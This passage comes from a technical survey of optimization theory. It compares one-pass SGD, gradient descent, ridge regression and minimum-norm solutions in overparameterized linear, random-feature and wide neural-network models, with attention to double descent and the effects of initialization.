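Their bounds also include a source of error missing from the earlier lower bound by Zou and colleagues. While SGD is still learning a strong direction, its errors randomly perturb the weights on weak directions, and later steps are too small to undo this. In the problem above, this contributes only about $\eta n^{0.9}/(2d)$ to the error, or one ten-millionth for a million examples and a step size of 1.

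In a related problem, one pass of SGD has a large advantage with only 500 training examples. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a signal direction of variance 100 among 50,000 directions of variance 1, again without label noise. To get exact formulas, they assume that every training input has the same signal coordinate and that the remaining parts are exactly orthogonal and equally long. Test inputs are Gaussian, and always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.

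With 500 examples, the minimum-norm solution has a test error of 0.25, while one pass of SGD with a step size of 0.00006 reaches about 0.017. The best combination of the training inputs has a test error of 0.01. With only about 15 examples, the best combination would already match the minimum-norm solution. The SGD step size is about 1.5 times the limit for repeated passes, and the first update moves the prediction on its example from 0 to 3, although the label is 1. At the end of the pass, the training error is about 1.4, which is worse than always predicting zero.

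Ranade and Sahai prove that for sample sizes well above 5 and well below 500 in this example, any combination of training inputs that predicts well on new data must have a large training error. They report the same pattern when training and test inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution.

### Why early stopping does not help gradient descent

In the noiseless problem of Wu and colleagues, gradient flow steadily raises the signal weight from zero towards a fraction $n^{0.1}/(1+n^{0.1})$ of its true value. Stopping earlier leaves the weight further below its true value, so the minimum-norm solution is the best point on the path.

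Wu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\ell^*$ be the cutoff between strong and weak directions for the minimum-norm solution, and $\bar\lambda$ its effective regularisation. Then for any stopping time, the average excess risk of gradient descent is at least a constant times

$$\sum_{i\le\ell^*}\lambda_i(w_i^*)^2\Big(\frac{\bar\lambda}{\lambda_i}\Big)^2 + \sum_{i>\ell^*}\lambda_i(w_i^*)^2 + \sigma^2\min\Big\{\frac{D}{n},1\Big\}.$$

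The effective dimension $D$ depends on the stopping time, as it does on the penalty in ridge regression. The first two sums are independent of the stopping time and equal, up to constants, the error that the minimum-norm solution makes on noiseless labels. In the hard example, $\bar\lambda$ is about $1/n$, and the first sum is $(n^{-1}/n^{-0.9})^2 = n^{-0.2}$.

In the proof, the gradient descent weights have the same form as the minimum-norm solution $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y$, with a matrix $\tilde A$ in place of $XX^\top$. Along each eigenvector of $XX^\top$, the eigenvalue of $\tilde A$ is that of $XX^\top$ divided by the fraction of the labels' component in that direction that gradient descent has fitted so far. That fraction is at most 1, so stopping early can only make the matrix larger, which shrinks the weight in each direction more. The proof assumes input coordinates with independent,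 symmetric distributions, which makes the interactions between directions average to zero. It also assumes a step size of at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$.

This lower bound also limits multi-pass SGD that picks each example independently, which on average does no better than gradient descent. With shuffled epochs, the first epoch is exactly one-pass SGD, so a run that stops there can beat gradient descent no matter when gradient descent stops. The run loses this advantage if it continues. With a million examples and a step size of 1, the excess risk is 0.0003 after the first epoch and climbs back to 0.04 as the weights converge to the minimum-norm solution.

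### When gradient descent is never much worse than SGD

SGD's large advantage depends on having many weak directions whose total variance is large. Wu and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the spectrum. For some constant $C$ and every threshold $\mu$ between 0 and $\lambda_1$,

$$\frac1\mu\sum_{\lambda_i<\mu}\lambda_i \;\le\; C\cdot\#\{i:\lambda_i>\mu\}.$$

The left side is the total variance of the directions with variance below $\mu$, divided by $\mu$. The right side counts the directions with variance above $\mu$. The condition requires the eigenvalues to fall fast and without large jumps.

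| Spectrum | Left side compared with the count | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_i = a^{-i}$, $a>1$ | bounded ratio | holds |
| $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$, $a>1$ | ratio about $1/(a-1)$ | holds |
| $\lambda_i = i^{-1}\log^{-a} i$, $a>1$ | ratio grows like $\log i$ | fails |
| One direction of variance $n^{-0.9}$, the rest $1/d$ | about $n$ against 1 at $\mu=1/n$ | fails |

Wu and colleagues show that, for spectra that satisfy the condition, gradient descent can be stopped at a time when its excess risk is within a constant factor of that of one-pass SGD. The theorem allows any true weights for which the signal variance is at most a constant times the noise variance, so it does not cover noiseless labels. It holds with probability approaching 1 as the number of learned directions grows.

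The condition works by controlling an extra term in the error of gradient descent. With $k^*$ strong directions, this term depends on

$$D_1 = k^* + \eta t\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i,$$

where $t$ is the stopping time. SGD's error instead depends on $k^*+(\eta t)^2\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2$, which a huge number of tiny eigenvalues barely affects. In the hard example with $\eta t=n/4$, the second quantity is about 1 and $D_1$ is about $n/4$. Under the spectrum condition the two agree up to a constant factor.

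The same condition excludes benign overfitting. Take any $k$ for which $\lambda_{k+1}$ is below $\lambda_1$, and set $\mu$ just above $\lambda_{k+1}$. At most $k$ directions are stronger than $\mu$, so the condition gives

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i \le C\,k\,\lambda_{k+1}.$$

Benign overfitting requires a cutoff $k$ much smaller than $n$ such that the eigenvalues after the $k$-th sum to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. Together, the two inequalities imply that $k$ is at least a constant fraction of $n$. The minimum-norm solution then fits noise in so many directions that its noise error cannot vanish.

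Gradient descent can do much worse than SGD even when the eigenvalues have a power-law upper bound. Wu and colleagues modify the hard example so that the $i$-th eigenvalue is at most of order $i^{-a}$ but the spectrum still has a jump. For $a=1.1$, SGD reaches an excess risk of about $1/n$, ignoring logarithms, while gradient descent cannot do better than order $n^{-1/2}$. The two rates match at $a=1.4$.

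### Negative ridge penalties

If the weak directions impose a ridge penalty of $1/n$, an explicit penalty of the opposite sign can cancel it. In the hard example, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ brings the signal weight to a share

$$\frac{n^{0.1}}{1+n\lambda+n^{0.1}}$$

of its true value. For a million examples, $\lambda=-0.99/n$ lowers the excess risk from 0.04 to about 0.000006. The penalty cannot go much further, because the eigenvalues of the weak part of $XX^\top$ are not exactly 1, and for $\lambda$ close enough to $-1/n$ the matrix in the ridge formula is nearly singular.

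In their simplified design, Ranade and Sahai derive the best penalty exactly. If $\gamma$ is the variance of the signal direction divided by that of a weak direction, the best penalty, with the weak variances scaled to add up to 1, is

$$\lambda = -\frac1n\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big).$$

The optimal ridge penalty is negative when the signal direction is stronger than the others, zero when all are equal, and positive when the signal direction is weaker. In this design, a ridge penalty only rescales the minimum-norm solution. Rescaling also works in the hard example, where multiplying the minimum-norm weights by 1.25 removes almost all of the error with a million examples. The rescaled model's predictions overshoot every training label by 25%.

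Negative penalties were known before this work. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) explained theoretically when they help, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) notes that experiments on real data have also found a negative penalty to be best. Wu and colleagues credit Tsigler and Bartlett with showing that such a penalty can beat the minimum-norm solution when there are many weights and little noise. They believe their theorem is the first to show that SGD can beat it on noiseless labels.

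Their guarantee that gradient descent is never much worse than ridge regression covers only penalties of zero or more. They conjecture that it extends to negative penalties if gradient descent can use steps up to twice the usual limit, which make the weights oscillate while the training error still falls. The hard example fits this conjecture. With a million examples, one gradient descent step of size $n^{0.9}$, about 25% above the usual limit, sets the signal weight almost exactly right. With noiseless labels and $d=n^2$, the excess risk is about 0.000002.

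Wu and colleagues leave open which method is best for noiseless or nearly noiseless regression. Kahalé partly answers this question for targets that depend mostly on the stronger directions. He proves a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from $n$ noiseless examples. For a range of these targets, the error of SGD with a ridge penalty in the first third of the pass matches that bound up to logarithmic factors.

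## Random features trained by SGD on handwritten digits

In *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021) compared one pass of SGD with the minimum-norm solution for linear regression on random features of the inputs, both in theory and on images of handwritten digits. SGD had slightly higher test error on the digits. When the model has more weights than examples, that difference comes entirely from noise they added to SGD's starting weights.

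### Bounds for one averaged pass

Each input $x$ has $d$ entries, and the features are

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\, g\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $W$ is an $m \times d$ matrix of random Gaussian numbers and $g$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. SGD uses each of the $n$ examples once, with step size

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_0\, t^{-\zeta}, \qquad 0 \le \zeta < 1,$$

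and returns the average of all the weight vectors it visited, including the start. With $\zeta=0$ the step size is constant.

The theorems cover a run that starts from zero weights, with $n$, $m$ and $d$ growing in proportion. They assume that $g$ has a bounded slope, that the features have no heavy tails, and that the target $f^*$ is a random-feature function with weights of bounded norm. These conditions are fairly weak, since most exact results for random features require inputs that are Gaussian or lie on a sphere.

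The excess risk splits into a bias, which is the error on noiseless labels, and a variance, which is the error from fitting label noise. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

$$\text{bias} \lesssim \gamma_0\,\|f^*\|^2\, n^{\zeta-1}, \qquad
\text{variance} \lesssim \gamma_0\,\sigma^2 \times
\begin{cases} m\,n^{\zeta-1} & \text{if } m \le n,\\ 1+n^{\zeta-1}+\dfrac{n}{m} & \text{if } m>n.\end{cases}$$

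The variance bound rises with the number of features up to $m=n$ and then falls towards a constant multiple of the noise variance. For 600 examples its second factor has these values:

| Features $m$ | Constant step ($\zeta=0$) | Decaying step ($\zeta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 600 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 601 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For the decaying step, the bound drops by a factor of 12 when the number of features $m$ increases from $n$ to $n+1$. The drop is an artefact of the proof, which uses one estimate for $m \le n$ and another for $m>n$. The first estimate is loose for a model whose only feature equals 1 for every input. In that case, averaged SGD with $\zeta=0.5$ has a noise error of about $\sigma^2/n$, as the plain average of the labels does, but the bound gives $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$, which is about 24 times larger for 600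 examples.

The constant that remains for very large $m$ may also be an artefact. Liu and colleagues compare their result with known lower bounds for linear regression, which are of order $\sigma^2(1/n+n/d)$ and go to zero as $d/n$ grows. They acknowledge that their own bound has an extra 1.

To check the shape of the bounds on real data, they computed each term in their proof for digit images, assuming label noise of variance 1. All the bias terms fell as features were added. One variance term peaked at the interpolation threshold, and the other two rose up to the threshold and then stayed level. The curves show how the terms depend on $m$, but they are rescaled, so test errors can't be read from them.

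### The experiment on threes and sevens

In 2021 Liu and colleagues trained a random-feature model to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, using 300 MNIST images of each. Their features were the cosine and sine of each of $m$ random projections, which approximate a Gaussian kernel. The model has $2m$ weights, so the interpolation threshold lies at $2m=600$. They ran SGD for one pass with $\gamma_0=1$ and $\zeta=0.5$, and repeated the experiment ten times for each number of features.

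Both SGD and the minimum-norm solution showed double descent, with a peak at the interpolation threshold. SGD's test error was slightly higher. The results appear only as curves, with no table of values.

Liu and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution, added Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every weight, and started SGD there, whereas the theorems start SGD from zero. They explain that a single pass needs a start close to the minimum-norm solution. Using this start requires first solving the problem that SGD is meant to solve.

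It also determines the result. Suppose $2m \ge n$, so that the minimum-norm solution fits every training example. If SGD started exactly there, every error would be zero and it would never move. Write the start as $w_{MN}+z$, where $z$ is the added noise. The error on an example then comes from $z$ alone, and each step changes only that part:

$$\theta_t = w_{MN} + \big(I-\gamma_t\,\varphi(x_t)\varphi(x_t)^\top\big)\cdots\big(I-\gamma_1\,\varphi(x_1)\varphi(x_1)^\top\big)\,z.$$

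SGD therefore returns the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the noise $z$ that remains after training. Since $z$ has mean zero, this part adds a non-negative amount to the average test error, so SGD had to be worse on average than the minimum-norm solution for every model above the threshold.

SGD's test error peaks where the minimum-norm solution's does because the weights SGD returns contain the minimum-norm solution in full. The experiment gives no evidence that one pass of SGD produces a peak by itself. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, gradient descent started from zero showed no peak after 100,000 steps.

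### How much of the starting noise remains

Every feature vector has length exactly 1, because the squares of the cosine and sine of the same number add up to 1. Before training, the noise $z$ therefore changes the prediction on any input by a random amount with variance 1. Steps of size at most 1 cannot increase this variance, so the noise adds at most 1 to the average test error. For comparison, always predicting zero gives a test error of 1 if the labels are $+1$ and $-1$.

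Liu and colleagues derive the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, averaged over the random projections. Let $q$ be the mean squared pixel value. One direction has variance of about $e^{-q}$, and the other $2m-1$ directions share the remaining $1-e^{-q}$, so each has variance of order $1/m$.

With $q=1$, the strong direction has variance 0.37 and the weak ones together have 0.63. One pass removes almost all the noise in the strong direction but at most about 3% of the noise in the weak ones. This is because the shrinking step sizes add up to only about 48 over the 600 examples, and with 600 random projections, no weak direction has a variance above about 0.0007. Averaging all the iterates removes even less. The remaining noise adds about 0.6 to the test error.

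The result depends on how the pixels are scaled. If they run from 0 to 1, the mean squared pixel value of MNIST images is about 0.11, the weak directions have a total variance of about 0.1, and the noise adds about 0.1. Liu and colleagues require only that $q$ is of order 1. They describe the difference as slight, which fits an increase of 0.1 better than one of 0.6. Both estimates are probably too high, because real digits vary mostly along a few directions, where one pass removes more of the noise.

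More training would have removed only part of the remainder because, by the formula for random starts, the noise in the null space never goes away. When $q=1$ and the model has 1,200 weights, roughly 0.3 of the 0.6 would stay in the null space, and the other half remains because training stops after one pass. At the threshold, the null space is empty, so all of the remainder comes from stopping early.

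Liu and colleagues did not run the digits experiment with less noise, with more passes or without averaging, which would have shown how much each choice contributes. The experiment is harder to interpret below the threshold because no weights fit all the labels there. Errors on the training data therefore remain even without added noise, and gradient noise and averaging have effects of their own.

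### A constant start and up to 100 epochs

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues started SGD from a vector with all entries equal to the same constant, rather than near the minimum-norm solution. They kept $\gamma_0=1$ and $\zeta=0.5$ and ran SGD for 50 or 100 epochs. The inputs were 50-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the target came from a different kind of kernel, and the labels had added noise of variance 0.01. The training sets had between 10 and 400 examples.

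The minimum-norm solution and SGD both showed double descent again, around $2m=n$. SGD's peak is better evidence of double descent under SGD here, because its initialization no longer contains the minimum-norm solution. Training for more epochs lowered SGD's test error, but it stayed slightly above that of the minimum-norm solution.

The shrinking step size is one of two effects that would produce this result. With 400 examples, if the decay continues from one epoch to the next, the step sizes add up to about 39 after one epoch, 280 after 50 and 400 after 100. So 100 epochs move SGD about ten times as far along the gradient-flow path as one epoch does, and the last 50 epochs add less than half as much distance as the first 50.

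The other effect comes from the initialization. Starting all the weights at any constant other than zero leaves a null-space component that training never removes. A constant starting vector also behaves much like a random one, because the sine features take random signs. For $q=1$ and a constant $c$, the contribution from the weak directions has variance of about $0.63\,c^2$ at initialization, the same as for random weights of variance $c^2$.

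Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether SGD converges to the minimum-norm solution as gradient descent does. The limit formula shows that it does for models that are linear in their trained weights, provided SGD starts from zero, makes multiple passes over the data and uses suitable step sizes.

Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, give a bound on how quickly training removes the starting weights. They study gradient descent on noiseless linear regression, starting from Gaussian weights of variance $s^2$. The bound on excess risk contains the term

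$$(1-\alpha\hat\lambda)^{2T}\,\big(\|w^*\|^2 + s^2(d+2)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $T$ the number of steps and $\hat\lambda$ the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$. This eigenvalue is tiny near the interpolation threshold, so the influence of the start lasts longest there. The bound can therefore peak at the threshold even without label noise.

The theorem also requires the trained weights to lie in the row space. They do when training starts from zero, but not when it starts from random weights and there are more weights than examples. For example, if $w^*=0$, every label is zero and the bound goes to zero after long training. But gradient descent converges to the null-space part of its random initial weights, which still gives wrong predictions.

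The missing term matters in the paper's simulation, which has 20 examples, up to 100 weights, a starting variance of $1/d$ and inputs with a variance of about 0.29 per entry. The random-start formula gives a permanent excess risk of about 0.15 at 40 weights and 0.23 at 100, on top of the minimum-norm solution's.

### Does constant-step SGD lose nothing?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the convergence rate of constant-step SGD is no worse than that of the minimum-norm solution. A convergence rate describes how fast the error falls as $n$ grows and ignores constant factors, so SGD could have twice the excess risk at every sample size and still have the same rate. The digits experiment does not test this conclusion because it uses a decaying step size.

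One argument for the claim concerns models with few features. With $m$ of order $\sqrt n$, the bias bound is of order $1/n$ and the variance bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, the best rate any method can achieve under the paper's assumptions. *Learning with SGD and Random Features* (2018) had already shown that SGD with about $\sqrt n$ features reaches optimal rates, with several combinations of step size, batch size and number of passes. But for 600 examples, $\sqrt n$ is about 24, and a model with 24 features is far too small to fit the training labels exactly. The argument therefore has no exact fit to compare with, and its benchmark is kernel ridge regression.

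For random-feature models with more features than examples, Liu and colleagues say the rates are difficult to compare, so they compare the shapes of the curves instead. They do compare orders for linear regression with more weights than examples, where their bound has the extra 1. With noisy labels and a fixed ratio $m/n$, neither the bound for SGD nor the error of the minimum-norm solution goes to zero, so there is no rate to compare, only the size of the error, which depends on the constants. The table compares the shape of their variance bound with the noise error from Mei and Montanari's formula, for ReLU features and three examples per input dimension.

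| Features per example | Noise error, minimum-norm solution | Upper bound for one-pass SGD, up to an unknown constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | $100\,\sigma^2$ | $2.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1.1 | $10\,\sigma^2$ | $1.9\,\sigma^2$ |
| 2 | $1.3\,\sigma^2$ | $1.5\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | $0.43\,\sigma^2$ | $1.1\,\sigma^2$ |

Close to the interpolation threshold, the claim understates SGD's advantage. The minimum-norm solution's error from noise grows without limit, while the bound on SGD's stays finite, so in large problems SGD started from zero has far less of this error. With many more features than examples, the bound is too weak to establish that SGD does as well as the minimum-norm solution.

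Without label noise, only the bias is left, and SGD's bound is of order $1/n$. Liu and colleagues point out that this is better than an earlier bound of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ for a solution given by an explicit formula, though that bound rests on different assumptions about the data. The assumptions behind the $1/n$ bound make the target very small. Their example of a target whose norm stays bounded in every dimension is a linear function $v^\top x$, with $v$ of length 1 and inputs on the unit sphere. Its mean square is about $1/d$. Since $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, always predicting zero also has an excess risk of order $1/n$ for this function.

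E, Ma and Wu (2021) prove in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that the test error of the minimum-norm solution is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the labels are noiseless. They first show that, with enough features, the minimum-norm weights have a norm of at most $2\|f^*\|$ in suitable units. They then bound the largest difference between training and test error over all weights of at most that norm. Because the minimum-norm solution has zero training error, this also bounds its test error.

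For 600 examples and a failure probability of 10%, the theorem requires at least 45 million features. The second step of the proof also applies to every other exact fit within the same norm limit, so the bound does not distinguish the minimum-norm solution from the others.

The $1/n$ bound for SGD and the $1/\sqrt n$ bound for the minimum-norm solution don't show which learns faster, because both are upper bounds and they rest on different assumptions. Yang and colleagues calculate that the minimum-norm solution's error on noiseless labels falls as $1/n^2$, which shows how far an upper bound can be from the true rate.

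### Longer runs from ordinary random weights

The closest later experiment on digits is in Liu and Flanigan's *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023). They trained random-feature models on small subsets of MNIST, such as 500 images, with up to five times as many features as examples. They initialized the trained weights randomly, with an expected squared norm of 1 for each output. By default they used mini-batches of 32, momentum, a constant step size and 1,000 epochs, with no weight decay, early stopping or added label noise. They repeated every run at least five times.

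Models near the threshold classified all training images correctly after about 50 epochs, but no peak in test error appeared in the first 200 epochs. A peak then grew as the training loss kept falling, although the training classifications no longer changed. With a smaller step size or larger batches, no peak appeared within 1,000 epochs, but one did after ten times as many updates.

They also solved the same problems directly by matrix factorisation, with a ridge penalty of only $10^{-8}$, which gives nearly the minimum-norm solution. Its test error at the peak approached that of random guessing, while SGD's error rose only slightly. The ordering was the opposite in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. With an ordinary start and a realistic number of epochs, SGD is much better than the minimum-norm solution at the threshold.

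With more than three features per example, reducing the step size barely changed test error. The directions that SGD learns last matter little in that range. Liu and Flanigan found similar results on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and in two-layer networks with both layers trained. They conclude from their experiments that double descent appears if and only if the optimiser reaches a low enough training loss. They add that the peak usually appeared only after 200 to 400 times as much training as it takes to fit the training labels, so it is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

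### Sharper theory since 2023

In *Online Learning for the Random Feature Model in the Student-Teacher Framework*, Worschech and Rosenow (2023) derived equations that describe one-pass SGD, in which every step uses a fresh example, throughout training. The labels are noiseless outputs of a single hidden unit, the "teacher". The step size shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The relative size of the gradient noise then also falls as $1/m$, so a very wide model follows a smooth path. Simulations with 100 input dimensions matched the equations.

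With enough fresh examples, SGD reaches the best weights for the given features. Its test error still levels off above zero if the number of features is any fixed multiple of the input dimension, because such a model can learn only the linear part of the teacher. For a ReLU teacher, the best linear fit with a constant term leaves about 18% of the mean square of the labels unexplained. The number of features needed to remove that error grows exponentially with the input dimension. Liu and colleagues measure error relative to the best weights for the given features, so their bounds do not include it.

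Lin and colleagues also show how the error of one-pass SGD depends on the number $M$ of random linear features. With eigenvalues $i^{-a}$ and target variances $i^{-b}$, the excess risk is of order

$$M^{-(b-1)} + n^{-(b-1)/a}$$

when $a \ge b > 1$, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the bounds by Liu and colleagues, this has a matching lower bound. The first term is the error of the best model with $M$ features, and the second is what one pass leaves unlearned. The label noise, of variance 1, adds about $\min\{M, n^{1/a}\}/n$, which is never larger than the other two terms together. For $a=2$, $b=1.5$ and 10,000 examples, the three terms have the following sizes, without constants.

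| Features $M$ | Error of the best model | Left unlearned by one pass | Error from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

SGD's test error has no peak at 10,000 features, where the number of weights equals the number of examples and the minimum-norm solution's noise error peaks. SGD's noise error stops growing at about 100 features, because SGD learns only about 100 directions in one pass, however many the model has. Adding more features then lowers the test error until the part SGD leaves unlearned accounts for most of it. One-pass SGD from zero therefore shows no double descent in this model. The variance bound of Liu and colleagues rises and then falls because it treats all weak directions as equally strong.

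The result also holds for a constant step size with averaged iterates, which is the method in the claim about convergence rates. In simulations with 100,000 examples and the same exponents, the excess risk of both one-pass and multi-pass SGD fell roughly as $M^{-0.5}$, matching the first term.

*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) also studies linear random features, trained by SGD with mini-batches drawn with replacement from a fixed training set. It derives sharp formulas for the test error of large models, splitting the error into a gradient-flow term and an SGD-noise term as Paquette and colleagues did. Because the formulas account for limited data, limited features and gradient noise together, they could predict the gap between SGD and the minimum-norm solution at any training time, including near the threshold, where the bounds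 of Liu and colleagues are too loose to predict it.

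## Wide neural networks with a random initial output

The random-feature models discussed so far train only their output layer. Ordinary neural networks train every layer, so their output is not linear in the weights. But if a network is wide enough, its weights barely move, and a linear model describes it throughout training. That model usually starts from a random function, and training removes only part of it.

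### The linearised network

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output, with all its weights in the vector $\theta$. Write $\theta_0$ for the starting weights, $f_0(x)$ for the initial output and $g(x)$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. For small changes in the weights,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f_0(x) + g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is a linear model with features $g(x)$ and trained weights $\theta-\theta_0$, plus a fixed function $f_0$. The linear model's kernel, $k(x,x') = g(x)^\top g(x')$, is called the neural tangent kernel.

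Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. A common initialisation gives each output weight a variance of 1/10,000, so its typical size is 0.01. The initial output is a sum of 10,000 terms of about that size with random signs, so its magnitude is about 1. Training can move every weight in a direction that helps, so raising a prediction by 1 takes a change of only about 0.0001 per output weight, or 1% of its size. The hidden weights move even less, because their gradients are about 100 times smaller. In a network 100 times wider, the relative changes would be ten times smaller, but the initial output would still be about 1.

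Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove that training all the weights of a wide network gives nearly the same function as training only the output weights of its linearised version. With $m$ hidden units, the difference is of order $1/\sqrt m$ at any time in training. The network therefore behaves like a random-feature model whose initial output is not zero. But if the network has larger initial output weights and multiplies its output by a fixed factor of $1/\sqrt m$, the hidden layer also contributes to learning, and the linear model has to include its weights.

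### What training leaves of the initial function

The displacement $\theta-\theta_0$ starts at zero, so gradient descent takes it to a minimum-norm solution. The labels it has to fit are $y - f_0(X)$, where $f_0(X)$ lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix with rows $g(x_i)^\top$, and write

$$M[z](x) = g(x)^\top J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} z$$

for the minimum-norm fit of any labels $z$. This fit is linear in $z$, so the trained network is

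$$f_\infty = f_0 + M[y-f_0(X)] = M[y] + \big(f_0 - M[f_0(X)]\big).$$

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) derived this result in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. The first term is the minimum-norm fit of the labels. The bracket is the error the same method would make in learning the initial function from its values at the training inputs. This error corresponds to the null-space part of the starting weights in the limit formula for linear models.

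The choice of loss function does not affect the end point of training, because every update is a combination of the gradients $g(x_i)$ under any loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four points, once with squared errors and once with fourth powers of the errors, and the two final functions overlapped on all test points. The result does not cover the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, because its minimum lies at infinitely large weights.

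Now average over random starts. Reversing the sign of every output weight reverses $f_0$ but leaves the kernel unchanged. The two starts are equally likely, so the terms linear in $f_0$ cancel, and the expected test error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\infty-f^*\|^2 = \|M[y]-f^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|f_0-M[f_0(X)]\|^2.$$

Here $f^*$ is the true function, and the norm is the root-mean-square value over test inputs. Neither part can be negative, so a random start never helps on average, just as in linear models.

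The second part is largest far from the training inputs. For a very wide ReLU network that trains only its output layer, with inputs of length 1 and standard Gaussian hidden weights, the kernel of two inputs at an angle $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\sin\alpha+(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha}{2\pi}.$$

Before training, the random output has a variance of 0.5 at every input. After the network fits a single example, the following variance remains:

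| Angle between the test input and the training input | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 0.015 |
| 30° | 0.11 |
| 60° | 0.31 |
| 90° | 0.45 |
| 180° | 0.50 |

In high dimensions, most test inputs are far from every training input, so this error falls slowly. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) shows that the test error of a wide network with ordinary random initialisation is at least of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. If the error falls at exactly this rate, halving it takes about 20 times as many examples when $d=10$ and about 20 billion times as many when $d=100$.

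Jin and Montúfar describe the fit $M$ explicitly for one-dimensional inputs. For some uniform initialisations, and apart from a straight-line adjustment to the labels, it is close to the natural cubic spline, the curve through the data with the least total squared curvature. This spline follows slow changes in the initial function but misses oscillations between the training points, so those oscillations remain in the trained network.

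### Two copies with opposite signs

Setting all the weights to zero makes the initial output zero, but the gradient is then zero too, and training cannot start. Very small weights shrink the kernel and slow training down. Zhang and colleagues instead use two copies of the network with identical starting weights, and train the combination

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}f(x;\theta) - \frac{1}{\sqrt2}f(x;\theta').$$

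Antisymmetrical initialisation gives two copies of a network the same initial weights and takes their difference, scaled by $1/\sqrt2$, as the output. The copies cancel at the start, so the initial output is zero everywhere. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, because the factor $1/\sqrt2$ enters it squared, and the total is unchanged. The copies receive opposite gradients and so move apart during training. In the linear regime, the result is exactly the minimum-norm fit $M[y]$, but the method needs twice as many weights.

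An earlier "doubling trick" copied only the units in the last hidden layer and gave the copies opposite output weights. In deeper networks this changes the kernel, because both copies use the same earlier layers and their gradients with respect to those layers cancel. The earlier layers therefore have no influence on learning initially.

### How the trick performed

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on ten points from the curve $\sin(4x)$, using two hidden layers of 5,000 units each. The ordinary network fitted the points with a curve that oscillated between them, while antisymmetrical initialisation gave a flatter curve. The formula for $f_\infty$ accurately predicted the ordinary network's output. Antisymmetrical initialisation, which doubles the network's size, also made training faster. The extra size does not explain the speed, because a network of the same size with independent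 random weights trained much more slowly.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on 400 Boston house prices and tested them on another 106. The formula again predicted the final outputs well, and the antisymmetrical network had a much lower test error. They report the errors only as curves.

The starting weights were ten times a common default for the sine curve and five times for the house prices. With these weights, the initial output was typically 14 to 20 in size on the sine task, where the target never exceeds 1, and 0.11 to 0.23 on the housing task, where the prices covered a range of length 1. At the default scale, the initial outputs would have been about 0.03 for the sine curve and at most about 0.01 for the house prices, too small to affect the test error much. Other common initialisations give outputs of about 1 at any width, and the trick matters more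 with those.

The third test was on MNIST, with four hidden layers of 400 units, the Adam optimiser and the cross-entropy loss. With antisymmetrical initialisation, training and test accuracy both exceeded 90% after one epoch. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence from outside the linear regime. But the learning rate was only $2\times10^{-7}$, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update. In one epoch of about 117 updates, each weight moved by about 0.00002, compared with a typical starting size of about 0.05 at the default scale, so the network was probably still close to its linearisation.

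### Training towards small weights

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, is another way to remove the initial function, but it too trades speed against fit. Bansal and colleagues work this out for a network with one weight in each of two layers, which predicts $w_2w_1x$. With input 1 and label 1, the smallest weights that fit are $w_1=w_2=1$. A decay of $\gamma$ makes the two weights equal at a rate proportional to $\gamma$, but the final prediction is $1-\gamma$. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the error ten times smaller and training ten times slower.

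Minnorm training gives each example a multiplier that accumulates the example's error. The multiplier keeps growing until the model fits the label, so the model can reach zero error even under strong weight decay. When training converges, the weight decay on the first layer exactly balances a linear combination of the training inputs. The first layer's weights must then lie in the row space of the training inputs, so no part of the initial weights remains outside it.

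In 2018 they tested this on a three-layer linear network with 300 hidden units and 150 examples. The teacher's weights had five times the variance of the label noise. Under gradient descent, the test error rose with the scale of the initial weights. Under Minnorm training, the test error averaged over 20 runs was the same at every scale and matched that of a network from which they had removed the frozen directions by hand.

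Bansal and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 800 units on 50,000 MNIST images and averaged the results over ten runs.

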